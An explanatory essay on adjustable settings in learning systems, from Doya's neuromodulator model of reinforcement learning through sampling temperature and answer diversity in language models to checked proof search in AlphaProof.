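The biggest gap in the isolated-cortex evidence for separating core and control is that no test can show whether the cortex still holds what it learned before the operation. It has no route to the muscles, and surgeons cannot restore its input. Ordinary sleep gives better evidence on this point. The cortex falls into slow waves every night, the arousal systems bring it back in the morning, and the sleeper keeps learned skills such as reading.

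## Reinforcement learners with settings modelled on brain chemicals

Kenji Doya proposed matching four brain chemicals to four quantities in reinforcement learning, and many agents with artificial "neuromodulators" still start from his proposal. A programmer can change a single number in an artificial agent, keep everything the agent has learned, and see what happens, whereas a drug given to a living brain usually changes several settings at once.

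### Doya's four assignments

In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) wrote that most learning robots worked only in the laboratory because an expert had to tune a few numbers, such as the learning rate, by trial and error for each task. Even very simple animals adapt to new surroundings without an expert, and Doya suggested that neuromodulators tune these settings in animals.

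A reinforcement learner stores a value V(s) for each state s it can be in. V(s) estimates all the reward still to come, with distant rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its size. If an action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, its merit is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means that the action turned out better than the stored value predicted, so researchers call δ the reward prediction error. The learner uses it to correct the stored value, and it also compares the δ of each available action when it chooses what to do:

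V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

P(i) = exp(βδᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βδⱼ)

Doya assigned one chemical to each of the four Greek letters.

| Chemical | Quantity | Effect of a higher level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dopamine | Prediction error δ | The stored value rises more |
| Serotonin | Discount factor γ | Distant rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature β | Choices are less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate α | Each surprise changes the stored value more |

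Suppose a state has a value of 10, and an action there brings a reward of 2 and leads to a state with a value of 12. With γ = 0.9, δ is 2 + 10.8 − 10 = 2.8, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the first state's stored value to 10.28. With γ = 0.5, δ is −2, and the same event lowers that value to 9.8.

The example also shows why γ is hard to separate from the core. The values 10 and 12 are sums of discounted rewards, so they depend on the γ used to learn them. If the agent learned them with γ at 0.9 and someone switches it to 0.5, the agent will make wrong predictions until it has relearned its values. Only β is fully separable, because anyone can change it in a trained agent, see the effect on the next choice and change it back. The learning rate has no effect while learning is off. Dopamine's δ isn't a setting, because it carries information about the task.

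### How the assignments have held up

The evidence for dopamine is the strongest. Midbrain dopamine cells fire more when a reward exceeds the prediction and less when it falls short. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana et al., 2024) cites later findings that complicate this account, showing that dopamine cells vary a great deal and also take part in movement and motivation.

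According to OIST, serotonin cells in rats fired more while the animals waited for food or water, and several laboratories then made animals more patient by activating such cells with light. But other experiments linked the same cells to switching choices when rewards reversed, and Grossman and colleagues proposed in 2021 that serotonin helps set the learning rate. Lee and colleagues left serotonin out of their agent because the findings don't converge on one interpretation.

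Experiments show that acetylcholine controls plasticity in several parts of the brain, which fits a learning rate. Noradrenaline's link to β depends on how the noradrenaline is released. Doya reasoned from the brief bursts that accompany focused behaviour, so more noradrenaline meant less random choice. Lee and colleagues reversed the relation because they reasoned from the lasting, tonic level. They propose an experiment to test the effect of the bursts alone, which a pill cannot isolate. Mice would choose between two water spouts while the researchers use light to excite or inhibit noradrenaline cells at the starting signal. If Doya is right, stronger bursts should make the choices less random.

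The four chemicals also don't work one at a time. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and describes a "many-to-one" mapping, in which several neuromodulators contribute to the same task. For example, acetylcholine, serotonin and the two chemicals that methylphenidate acts on are all candidates for controlling the learning rate. A research project listed on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, starts from the observation that the brain releases neuromodulators simultaneously onto cells with receptors for all of them, and that their joint effect is largely unknown. Doya's table is therefore too simple as a theory of the brain, but engineers can still use it because every such learner has the four quantities, whatever the chemicals do.

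### Letting uncertainty set the controls

Lee and colleagues built an agent, Doya-DaYu, that sets its own temperature and learning rate. It combines Doya's assignments with Yu and Dayan's two kinds of uncertainty. The agent plays a bandit problem, where it has to find the best of several options that each give a random reward.

The agent is really a group of learners that estimate the arms' values in parallel. Their disagreement about an arm measures unexpected uncertainty, E. The scatter of the arm's payouts around the estimate measures expected uncertainty, A. The settings follow from these:

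α = E / (E + A)

T = 1/β = the average of E over all arms

Suppose E is 4 and A is 1 for every arm. The learning rate is then 0.8 and the temperature is 4, so the agent tries nearly every arm and moves its estimates most of the way towards each new payout. As the learners come to agree and E falls to 0.1, the learning rate drops to 0.09 and the temperature to 0.1, and the agent keeps to the arm it rates highest. If the payouts then change, the learners disagree again and both settings rise, whereas a fixed cooling schedule would not respond to the change.

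The test had five arms with average payouts between −5 and 5. After every 500 pulls, the payouts had a 40 per cent chance of changing. Lee and colleagues ran the test 210 times, comparing the Doya-DaYu agent with an ordinary softmax agent and with Discounted-UCB, which gives older observations less weight and adds a bonus to arms whose payouts are uncertain. Both settings of the Doya-DaYu agent jumped when the payouts changed and then decayed. The agent lost more reward than the other two just after a change, but it was losing less by the end of each stretch, and its total losses were lower. Its advantage grew with the number of changes.

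Versions of the agent that received the true uncertainties did better still, so the control rule seems sound and the weak point is the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty. The temperature rule is also sensitive to the scale of the payouts. E is a variance, so multiplying every payout by ten makes E a hundred times larger but the differences in value only ten times larger. The agent would then choose more randomly, even though the problem is otherwise the same. The learning rate is a ratio, so it doesn't change with scale. A temperature rule of this kind needs recalibrating for each core.

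The agent in Zhang, Su and Li's *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) responds in nearly the opposite way. A number called meta-trust falls quickly when the agent's prediction errors become more variable and recovers slowly when they become steadier. The learning rate follows meta-trust, and when meta-trust is below a threshold, the controller can shrink updates but never enlarge them. In simulated control tasks with corrupted rewards, this agent received more reward on average than methods designed for robustness, and its training collapsed less often in the late stages.

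Surprise thus speeds up learning in one agent and slows it down in the other. Each response suits its own problem, because an agent should learn new values when the world changes and keep its old ones when the reward is corrupted. An agent that can't tell these cases apart has no safe rule. The first kind would learn quickly from a false reward that looked like a change in the world, and the second would stop learning after a real change, when it most needed to learn. Failing to learn is the easier mistake to repair, because bad learning damages the core.

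### Training a temperament

In *Mood Manifolds*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, Fumarola and Ruan make the most direct claim that a few numbers can change an agent's character. Their agent plays Pac-Mind, a maze game like Pac-Man. It earns 1 point for a pellet, 10 for a power pellet and 50 for capturing a ghost. If it runs into a dangerous ghost, it loses 100 points and the game ends. The agent's "mood" consists of three numbers. A dopamine gain multiplies the prediction error, one serotonin number rewards varied choices, and a second serotonin number subtracts points for being near a ghost. A second game, MiniHack HazardRooms, has lava and spikes instead of ghosts.

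The table combines their results with those on their summary page, *Mood Swings*. The settings are in the order gain, variety, risk.

| Setting | Pac-Mind score | Fatal collisions | MiniHack score | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (1, 0, 0) | 134 | 2.1% | 94 | 4.1% |
| High dopamine (4, 0, 0) | 155 | 4.2% | 116 | 12.3% |
| High serotonin (1, 0.05, 1) | 124 | 0.7% | 85 | 1.3% |
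| Mixed (4, 0.05, 1) | 142 | 1.8% | 105 | 4.9% |

Fumarola and Ruan's experiment shows that training under different settings produces agents with different temperaments, which is a much weaker result than control over a finished agent. They describe a single network that switches from impulsive to cautious play when someone rewrites three numbers, with no change to its weights. Their algorithm doesn't support this description, because all three numbers appear only in the rule that updates the weights, and they trained new networks from scratch for each of 36 settings. Learning was off during the tests, so rewriting the numbers then could not have changed any move. They do show one mid-game switch, after which the agent becomes more cautious within tens of steps, but they call the plotted traces "illustrative".

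It is not obvious why the dopamine gain made such a difference. Multiplying every prediction error by four would ordinarily act like a fourfold learning rate. But the training method, Adam, divides each correction by the typical size of recent ones, which should cancel most of a constant gain.

Separate runs show that the caution comes from the risk number. Collisions fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent with only the risk number switched on, and rose slightly, to 2.5 per cent, with only the variety number on. The risk number scales a danger signal that the programmers wrote, based on the distance to the nearest dangerous ghost. Because that signal relies on knowledge of the task, a game without ghosts would need a new one.

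One network can learn several styles of behaviour if it receives the setting as an input during training. DeepMind's Agent57, presented in 2020, learned a range of behaviours this way, from highly exploratory to purely reward-seeking, each with its own discount factor. A small bandit algorithm picked which one to use in the next game. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a well-known Atari benchmark. Pislar and colleagues later studied when an agent should explore, and let theirs switch behaviour within a game, for example when rewards differed from its earlier prediction. In such agents the control is separate from the weights at the time of use, but the ability to respond to it is learned in training and stored in the weights.

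### A controller for every neuron

All these agents use one number for the whole system. Work on finer controls goes back at least to two papers from 2018. In *Neuromodulated Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, an artificially evolved controller sets the learning parameters layer by layer. In *Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours*, a second network uses information about context and feedback to set the response curves of the neurons in a main network.

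Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of control to individual neurons in *NeuMoSync*. They wanted to solve plasticity loss, the tendency of networks trained on a series of tasks to get worse at learning new ones. NeuMoSync is an image classifier, not a reinforcement learner, but its control layer is the most developed of the systems here.

It keeps two copies of the core. The main network, with weights θ, learns quickly from current data. A consolidated copy, φ, moves a thousandth of the way towards the main network at each update and so holds a long average. A controller receives the current image and a short description of every neuron, including how active it has been. For each neuron it then outputs four numbers, two of which mix the copies:

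w = aθ + cφ

The other two change the neuron's response to negative input and add a constant to its output. In the smaller networks, the controller accounts for 5 to 8 per cent of the weights, and it learns by ordinary training along with the core.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent over long sequences of tasks. The competing methods in the third column are designed to preserve plasticity or old knowledge. Those in the last column, MAML and ANML, were trained on similar tasks beforehand.

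| Benchmark and what changes between tasks | NeuMoSync | Best rival | Best with prior practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random Label CIFAR-10: arbitrary labels for photos | 64.7 | 38.2 | 21.6 |
| Random Label MNIST: arbitrary labels for digits | 58.7 | 36.4 | 20.2 |
| Shuffle CIFAR-10: names of the categories | 92.8 | 90.1 | 92.4 |
| Permuted MNIST: order of the pixels | 74.4 | 69.4 | 60.4 |
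| Class Split CIFAR-100: new categories | 78.7 | 72.5 | 80.1 |
| Class Split Tiny ImageNet: new categories | 86.4 | 84.3 | 88.2 |

NeuMoSync's large gains are on the two random-label benchmarks, where the network has to memorise pairings that follow no pattern. Elsewhere it beats the ordinary methods by two to six points, but it does worse than prior practice on both benchmarks with new categories.

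The controller's behaviour on the random photo labels looks a little like a change of mode. When a new task begins and errors jump, it weakens the influence of the main network. Much later in training, when accuracy starts to fall, it brings in the consolidated copy and accuracy recovers, though nobody programmed either response. But consolidation here is just averaging, which doesn't protect old tasks well enough by itself, so Razavi Rohani and colleagues added replay from a store of 4,000 past examples. On a version of CIFAR-100 split into separate tasks, the controller with replay still had only 19 per cent accuracy on earlier tasks at the end of training, compared with 7 per cent for replay alone and 25 per cent for a specialised method.

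This system's controller is physically separate from its core, but removing it also removes part of what the system has learned. When Razavi Rohani and colleagues reset the controller to random weights after every task, accuracy over the last tenth of the random-label photo tasks fell from 69 to 58 per cent, even with four times as much training per task. They conclude that the controller had learned a general way of adjusting neurons that carries over from one task to the next.

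### One dial, many dials or a bundle

Razavi Rohani and colleagues also used NeuMoSync to test a single dial directly, replacing each neuron's own mixing numbers, a and c, with one pair shared by every neuron. Performance fell, most clearly towards the end of Shuffle CIFAR-10, but it didn't collapse. The test favoured the global dial, because each neuron kept its own values for the other two numbers. Still, neurons in the same layer tended to follow similar trends, and the team suggests that controlling groups of neurons might be much more efficient than controlling each one, and work nearly as well.

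Finer control creates a problem for the hypothesis because the settings may contain the task itself. A dial with ten positions can carry about three bits, too few to hold a skill, but a thousand independent dials can carry over three thousand, which may be enough. *NMDA-driven dendritic modulation enables multitask representation learning in hierarchical sensory processing pathways* describes a network designed to work this way. It solved many classification tasks with one shared set of connection weights, and only the adjustments to individual neurons differed from task to task. Those adjustments are effectively trained parameters. Per-neuron control can therefore outperform a global dial partly by giving up the dial's advantages, including that a person can easily inspect it.

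*Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) proposes an agent that keeps a few packages of settings, each with its own preferences about outcomes, leanings towards certain actions, and precision (inverse temperature). The agent estimates how likely each situation is and weights the packages accordingly. If it is 70 per cent sure that the world is volatile, the package for volatile conditions gets 70 per cent of the weight.

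Poschl simulated a two-armed bandit in which the agent could also ask for a hint that was right 85 per cent of the time. In volatile periods, the better arm gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the arms swapped roles every ten trials. In stable periods, the better arm gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the arms did not swap. An agent with two packages asked for hints on about 64 per cent of trials in volatile periods and 25 per cent in stable ones.

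Temperature is a limited control because it never changes the order of the options. It can't, on its own, make a learner prefer asking for a hint in one situation and acting at once in another. In proof and idea search, lowering the temperature likewise won't make a prover prefer checking a step to taking the next one.

The simulations add less than this argument does. Poschl fitted three models to the simulated choices: one with fixed precision, one that lowers precision when it is unsure which arm is better, and one with packages. On choices generated by the package model, the package model scored 73 against 162 and 181 for the others, where lower is better. On choices from the two simpler models, the fixed model won, with the package model more than 40 points behind. The extra settings therefore improve the fit only when the behaviour depends on them. Poschl also reports that the fitted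 precision was 5.0 in both packages, and concludes that the packages worked mainly through the leaning towards hints. But the simulated agent had precisions of 2.0 and 4.0, and the search allowed only 1.0, 2.5 and 5.0. The fit therefore missed a real difference and is weak evidence that precision doesn't matter.

OIST's chapter describes a study of rats choosing between two options. A model that switches between a few discrete states, each with its own way of choosing, fitted the rats' choices better than standard reinforcement learning did. This gives some support for lasting modes over one continuously adjusted value, but it doesn't show which settings a mode contains.

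### What a bandit can tell us about a reasoner

Li, Sisman and colleagues (2026), in *Position Paper*, still call neuromodulation in artificial networks "underexplored", and the experiments above use only slot machines, mazes and image labels. The great advantage of these tasks is that the experimenter knows the right answer. Lee and colleagues could give their agent the true uncertainty and measure how much worse it did with its own estimates. Nobody can do that for a system looking for a proof. If a control rule fails on a slot-machine task even with perfect information, there is little reason to try it on something larger.

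Success in a bandit task transfers less well to proof and idea search. A player who picks the best arm 90 per cent of the time is doing well, since each bad pull loses only one payout. A reasoner that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete a fifty-step proof about once in 200 attempts, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Every pull also returns a number that can be used to raise or lower the temperature, whereas a long argument may get no feedback until someone checks it, too late to adjust the temperature for any of its steps. Finally, a bandit task lists its options in advance, but a system searching for ideas has to produce them, and a higher temperature can only bring out ideas to which the core already gives some probability.

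Experiments on small tasks also can't show whether a mode is mostly a setting or mostly a skill. Exploring and exploiting a slot machine take the same skill, pulling an arm, so changing a setting is enough to switch between them. But checking a proof and inventing one may take different skills, and experiments on an agent that has neither can't show whether changing a setting would switch between them.

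## Temperature and the search for ideas in language models

A language model can both check an argument and suggest a new one, so it allows a test that a slot machine doesn't. Raising the sampling temperature, the obvious way to make the model explore, makes the choice of each next word more random, but a search for ideas needs variety in what the whole answer says. For example, "Time is a river that carries us all" and "Time is a river, and nobody swims upstream" share few words after the first four but make the same comparison.

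Suppose one word in a model's answer decides between a common idea, with a 98 per cent chance, and an unusual one, with a 2 per cent chance. The model then writes a hundred more words, each time with a 99.9 per cent chance of choosing a suitable word and a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing a wrong one. At T = 1, the unusual idea appears in one answer in fifty, and about 90 per cent of answers contain no wrong word. At T = 2, the unusual idea appears in one answer in eight, but only about 4 per cent of answers contain no wrong word. Because the same temperature applies to every word, raising it to make the unusual idea more likely also makes errors more likely in the other hundred words.

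### Stories at seven temperatures

In an early test, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, a single prompt, "Write a story.", at seven temperatures between almost 0 and 2. Thirty-six people read five stories each. They judged how novel and how typical each story was compared with the one the model writes when it always picks the most likely word, and rated how coherent and how hard to follow it was.

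Novelty rose by 0.31 points on a five-point scale, and difficulty by 0.24, for each extra unit of temperature. Going from 0 to 2 therefore raised novelty by about 0.6 points and reduced clarity by about half a point. Typicality and cohesion did not change significantly. The study had only 31 stories, and the model could choose only from the 50 most likely words at each step, which probably kept the stories written at the highest temperatures readable.

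Peeperkorn and colleagues also generated a hundred stories at each temperature and measured how far each was in meaning from the most likely story. The ranges of these distances overlapped heavily across temperatures. A higher temperature made an unusual story more likely to appear in a small sample, but the model could also produce stories that unusual at a lower temperature.

Raising the temperature does much more harm on tasks with one right answer. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, tested a smaller and newer Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It solved 77 per cent when it always took the most likely word, 70 per cent at T = 0.5, 62 per cent at T = 1 and 45 per cent at T = 1.5. Low temperature therefore suits careful work, at least in this model. There is much weaker evidence that high temperature suits idea search.

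### The same ideas from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured variety on a larger scale by having 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times at T = 1. The requests came from real conversations with chatbots. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers so that the researchers could score how close two answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

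They then raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p sampling, which keeps high-temperature text readable by discarding words far less likely than the most likely one. Extreme repetition fell, but 61 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8. Different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, so using several models adds less variety than one might hope. For example, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

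A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison with random pairs exaggerates the effect, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format whatever ideas they contain. When they paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after a fairer comparison.

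Direct counts of ideas also show strong concentration. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the study's twelve topics, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Neither team reports a baseline of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set through crowdsourcing but suspected that language models had written most of it. It is therefore unclear whether the models are any narrower than people.

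### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt increases variety more than changing the temperature does. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model five times for a joke about coffee and got the same joke about a mugging each time. When they asked for five jokes with their probabilities, they got five different ones.

They trace the repetition to the people who rate answers for training. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the more familiar text more helpful, where familiar means likelier under a base model. If w is the weight that raters give to familiarity, and k is how strongly training holds the model to its base version, the best the trained model can do is

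P(answer) ∝ P_base(answer)ˢ × exp(quality/k), with s = 1 + w/k

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Raising probabilities to the power s has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/s. With s = 5, a joke twice as likely as another in the base model becomes 32 times as likely. Training has in effect built a low temperature into the weights. Users can't simply cancel it by raising the sampling temperature, because that acts on each word rather than on whole answers.

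The table gives average diversity scores across the models tested, where 100 would mean that the answers have nothing in common.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list accounts for most of the gain, from about 60 per cent of it for stories to almost 90 per cent for jokes. Asking for probabilities as well adds the rest, though perhaps not reliably. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested requests for up to a hundred answers to simple questions. GPT-4o's coverage score was 93 per cent when it was simply asked for all answers and 87 per cent when it was also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did about equally well with either request.

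The scores in the table use the kind of similarity measure that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise, but human judges broadly agreed with the scores. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, the judges rated pairs of jokes 1.8 when the jokes were requested one at a time, 2.9 when requested as a list and 3.0 when requested with probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* also describes a way to adjust variety without changing the temperature. When the prompt asked for answers with probabilities below a stated threshold, lowering the threshold made the answers more varied.

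Other work suggests that the core already contained the variety. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that a Llama model gave a degenerate spread of answers at both T = 0.2 and T = 1 when asked repeatedly to name one destination for travellers from a given airport, but gave a rich distribution when asked for the whole distribution at once. According to *String Seed of Thought* (2025), models often struggle to choose at random from a distribution that they can describe accurately.

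Changing the prompt also has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. These prompts seem to have spread the answers more evenly over mostly the same ideas.

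### Entropy collapse

Human ratings are only one source of narrowing. Developers also train thinking models by reinforcement learning on maths and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer and reward a correct one. This narrows the model's choices as well, and researchers measure the narrowing with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The number exp(H) is easier to picture because it is the effective number of options. Two equally likely words give exp(H) = 2, and a choice whose outcome is certain gives 1. For the three options with values 2, 1 and 0 in the first section's temperature table, exp(H) is 1.1 at T = 0.25, 2.3 at T = 1 and 2.9 at T = 4.

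Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families and tracked the average entropy of their word choices. It fell steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero. Of 2,400 training steps, the first 200 used up 73 per cent of the entropy that the models lost and produced 76 per cent of the improvement in test scores. The two quantities followed a simple curve:

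R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is the score on test problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data. If a = 10 and b = 60, a model that effectively chooses between two words scores 40, and one with no choice left scores 50. This is the maximum score, b − a, because entropy can't fall below zero. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 36 steps and predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't change the curve.

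The curve describes how much exploration a model loses as it learns which options work. Once it has none left, it produces no new solutions for further training to reward. The curve doesn't show that low entropy causes high scores. Setting the temperature to zero also removes all the randomness, but only training changes which option the model ranks first.

Entropy falls because rewarding a choice that was already likely makes the model more certain, and early in training most rewards go to likely choices, which are often correct. Rewarding a rare choice makes the model less certain. Cui and colleagues therefore limited the updates on the small share of words where high probability and high reward went together most strongly. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software they used, reports average gains over the standard method of 2.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model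 and 6.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. The ceiling thus applies to training that does nothing to protect entropy. Cui and colleagues add that other teams, using different models or data, have seen entropy behave differently.

Entropy collapse also makes uncertainty harder to use as a signal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe collapse to worse calibration, meaning a poorer match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Doya-DaYu agent raised its own temperature when it was unsure, but the same rule would not raise the temperature of a language model that is confidently wrong.

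### Forks in the reasoning

Average entropy doesn't show how much uncertainty varies between words. Most words in a chain of reasoning are nearly certain given the earlier ones, but at a few, the reasoning could go in different directions. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps, such as "first", "because" and "however", and reports that models tend to check and correct themselves where entropy is high.

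According to *PEAR* (2025), Wang and colleagues found in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) that reinforcement learning works mainly by improving these high-entropy words, the minority that set the direction of the reasoning. If so, much of the skill of reasoning lies in choosing well at these forks. Raising the temperature uniformly makes the choice at every fork more random and introduces errors in the text between forks.

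In the example of the hundred words, raising the temperature only at the fork would produce the unusual idea in one answer in eight and still leave 90 per cent of answers without a wrong word. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) describes a design that could do this. Small added units use the model's internal activity to predict a temperature for each word, along with a cut-off for unlikely words. They add only 1 to 2 per cent to the running time. But the units have to learn where the forks are, which is a kind of knowledge about reasoning.

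### A controller that mistakes maths for brainstorming

Kong and Lin built a controller that is close to what the hypothesis calls for. It sets the temperature once per prompt, using the activity halfway through the network to place the prompt among nine kinds of situation. They chose a temperature for each kind by hand, including 0.30 for rigorous prompts, 1.40 for brainstorming and 1.50 for playful ones. The controller blends these temperatures according to where the prompt falls. They trained it on about 34,000 prompts that GPT-4o had labelled.

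For open-ended requests, a judging model preferred the controller's answers to a reference 30 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the best fixed temperature. In simulated social situations, the controller met 80 per cent of the goals, against 78 per cent for a fixed temperature of 0.7, a difference that could be due to chance. It did worse on both tests when it used the temperature of the nearest kind instead of blending temperatures, which is weak evidence against the idea of a few sharply separate modes.

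The controller failed on the maths problems. It placed only 5 per cent of them nearest to "rigorous" and 25 per cent nearest to "brainstorming", and gave them temperatures between 0.82 and 0.88. Accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when the model always chose the most likely word. Kong and Lin explain that a bare maths problem contains few clues about a social setting. The controller had learned to recognise the tone of a conversation, so it did not detect that these problems needed care. Kong and Lin suggest using a standard setting for such prompts instead.

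Their method also needs access to a model's hidden activity, which the companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini don't give to outside users.

Other researchers train the switch into the model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes training a model to give different kinds of answer in response to explicit mode markers in the input, much as Agent57 learned a range of behaviours and received the chosen one as an input. *PRISM* (2026) likewise describes training a model to produce varied answers on demand, because it attributes part of the loss of diversity to the learned weights, and sampling rules can't repair that part. It reports that models trained this way keep more variety during later reinforcement learning on maths and code.

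### The daydreaming loop

All these methods run only when someone asks a question. In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the writer Gwern Branwen suggests that language models lack insight partly because they never think in the background, as people do when an idea comes to them unprompted. A model's weights are also frozen, so it can't build on what it has just worked out.

He proposes a loop that runs without a prompt. A program draws two concepts at random from a memory. One model, the generator, looks for a link between them that isn't obvious, and a second, the critic, rejects links that aren't valuable. The loop saves the remaining links to the memory, where each can become half of a later pair. Because the randomness comes from the choice of concepts, the generator can write at a low temperature and stay coherent. The software engineer Sean Goedecke sees the loop as an example of scaffolding,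 the ordinary code that supplies a model's inputs and acts on its outputs.

Gwern expects the cost to be high, because few pairs lead to useful ideas, and calls it a "daydreaming tax" that may be necessary for new ideas. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 concepts make about 50 million pairs, and trying them all at a tenth of a cent each costs $50,000. If one pair in 20,000 yields a good idea, the loop can find 2,500 good ideas at $20 each.

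Judging by the same figures, the critic's errors are probably a bigger problem than the cost. If the critic wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the worthless links, it saves 500,000 of them, and at most one saved link in 200 is any good. The loop then feeds the saved links back in as raw material. Evolutionary search in mathematics can avoid much of this problem when a program scores each proposal, but no program can score an idea about history or design.

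Few tests of the loop exist. *Daydream // Residue* documents a small personal version that samples saved notes and articles on a schedule and looks for the same mechanism under different names in unrelated fields. A separate evaluator decides what to keep. Most runs produce nothing, and the site lists 18 entries. That fits Gwern's expectation of a low hit rate, but the project has no comparison or measure of quality, so it can't show whether the ideas it keeps are worth the compute used to find them.

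### Temperature and the four tests

Temperature passes the first test here as easily as it did in reinforcement learners. It also selects among a model's existing skills without adding new ones. The Llama model did its best maths with randomness switched off, so its ability to solve the problems doesn't depend on temperature. In idea search, models gave much more varied jokes at an unchanged temperature when asked for five, which means that the core already had the ability to find other ideas and that temperature was a poor way to reach it.

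The same temperature can affect different models very differently, especially after reinforcement learning. If a base model gives two options probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, T = 2 changes them to 67 and 33 per cent. If reinforcement learning has raised the preferred option to 99.9 per cent, T = 2 lowers it only to 97 per cent. A temperature used for search may therefore produce nonsense from one model and almost no exploration from another.

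Temperature does worst on the requirement that a control change only what it is meant to change. In stories, clarity fell nearly as fast as novelty rose. In maths, accuracy was about a fifth lower at T = 1 than when the model always chose the most likely word, and about two fifths lower at T = 1.5. Varying the prompt avoids most of this damage, but a prompt is less clearly a control variable, because its author can put any amount of knowledge about the task into it.

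## Mathematical systems that search for ideas and then prove them

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so a system that looks for proofs is free to guess. Engineers have used this to separate idea search from proof more cleanly in mathematics than in most other fields. Their systems usually switch between the two through a new prompt, a different program or an outside checker, and seldom through a global setting such as temperature.

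### Guessing with a checker

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which theorems and proofs are both code. The user states a goal, and each command in the proof must either prove the goal or replace it with simpler ones. Suppose the goal is to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. One command can write the numbers as 2a and 2b, which leaves the goal of showing that 2a + 2b is twice some whole number, and the next can give a + b as that number. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a small trusted program called the kernel has to check every proof before anyone accepts it.

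AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning method that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Finding a proof is a little like playing one of these games. The current goal is the position, each possible command is a move, and the player wins when no goals are left. The moves branch into a tree too large to explore completely. With ten plausible commands at each point, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps. The trained model picks the branches worth trying, Lean rejects commands that don't work, and the search can go back and try another branch.

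A prover can tolerate more randomness when every step is checked. In the first section's temperature example, a ten-step proof succeeded only if the system picked the top-scoring option at every step. The table gives the average number of steps such a system would write to get one complete proof. In the middle column, the proof is checked only at the end, and the system starts again if it is wrong. In the last column, a checker rejects each bad step at once.

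| T | Check at the end | Check at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | about 590 | 15 |
| 4 | about 60,000 | 24 |

When a checker tests every step, the hot system needs only a little over twice as many steps as the cold one. Real proofs are harder, because Lean also accepts valid steps that don't help complete the proof, and only the trained model can steer the search away from those. Still, a prover with a checker has much less need for the low temperature that the hypothesis assigns to proof.

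### Learning during the attempt

To start AlphaProof's training, a version of Gemini translated about a million maths problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Over several weeks AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. Each proof that Lean verified went back into training and made the model better at harder problems.

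The company then tried the system on that year's Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five contestants had solved, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

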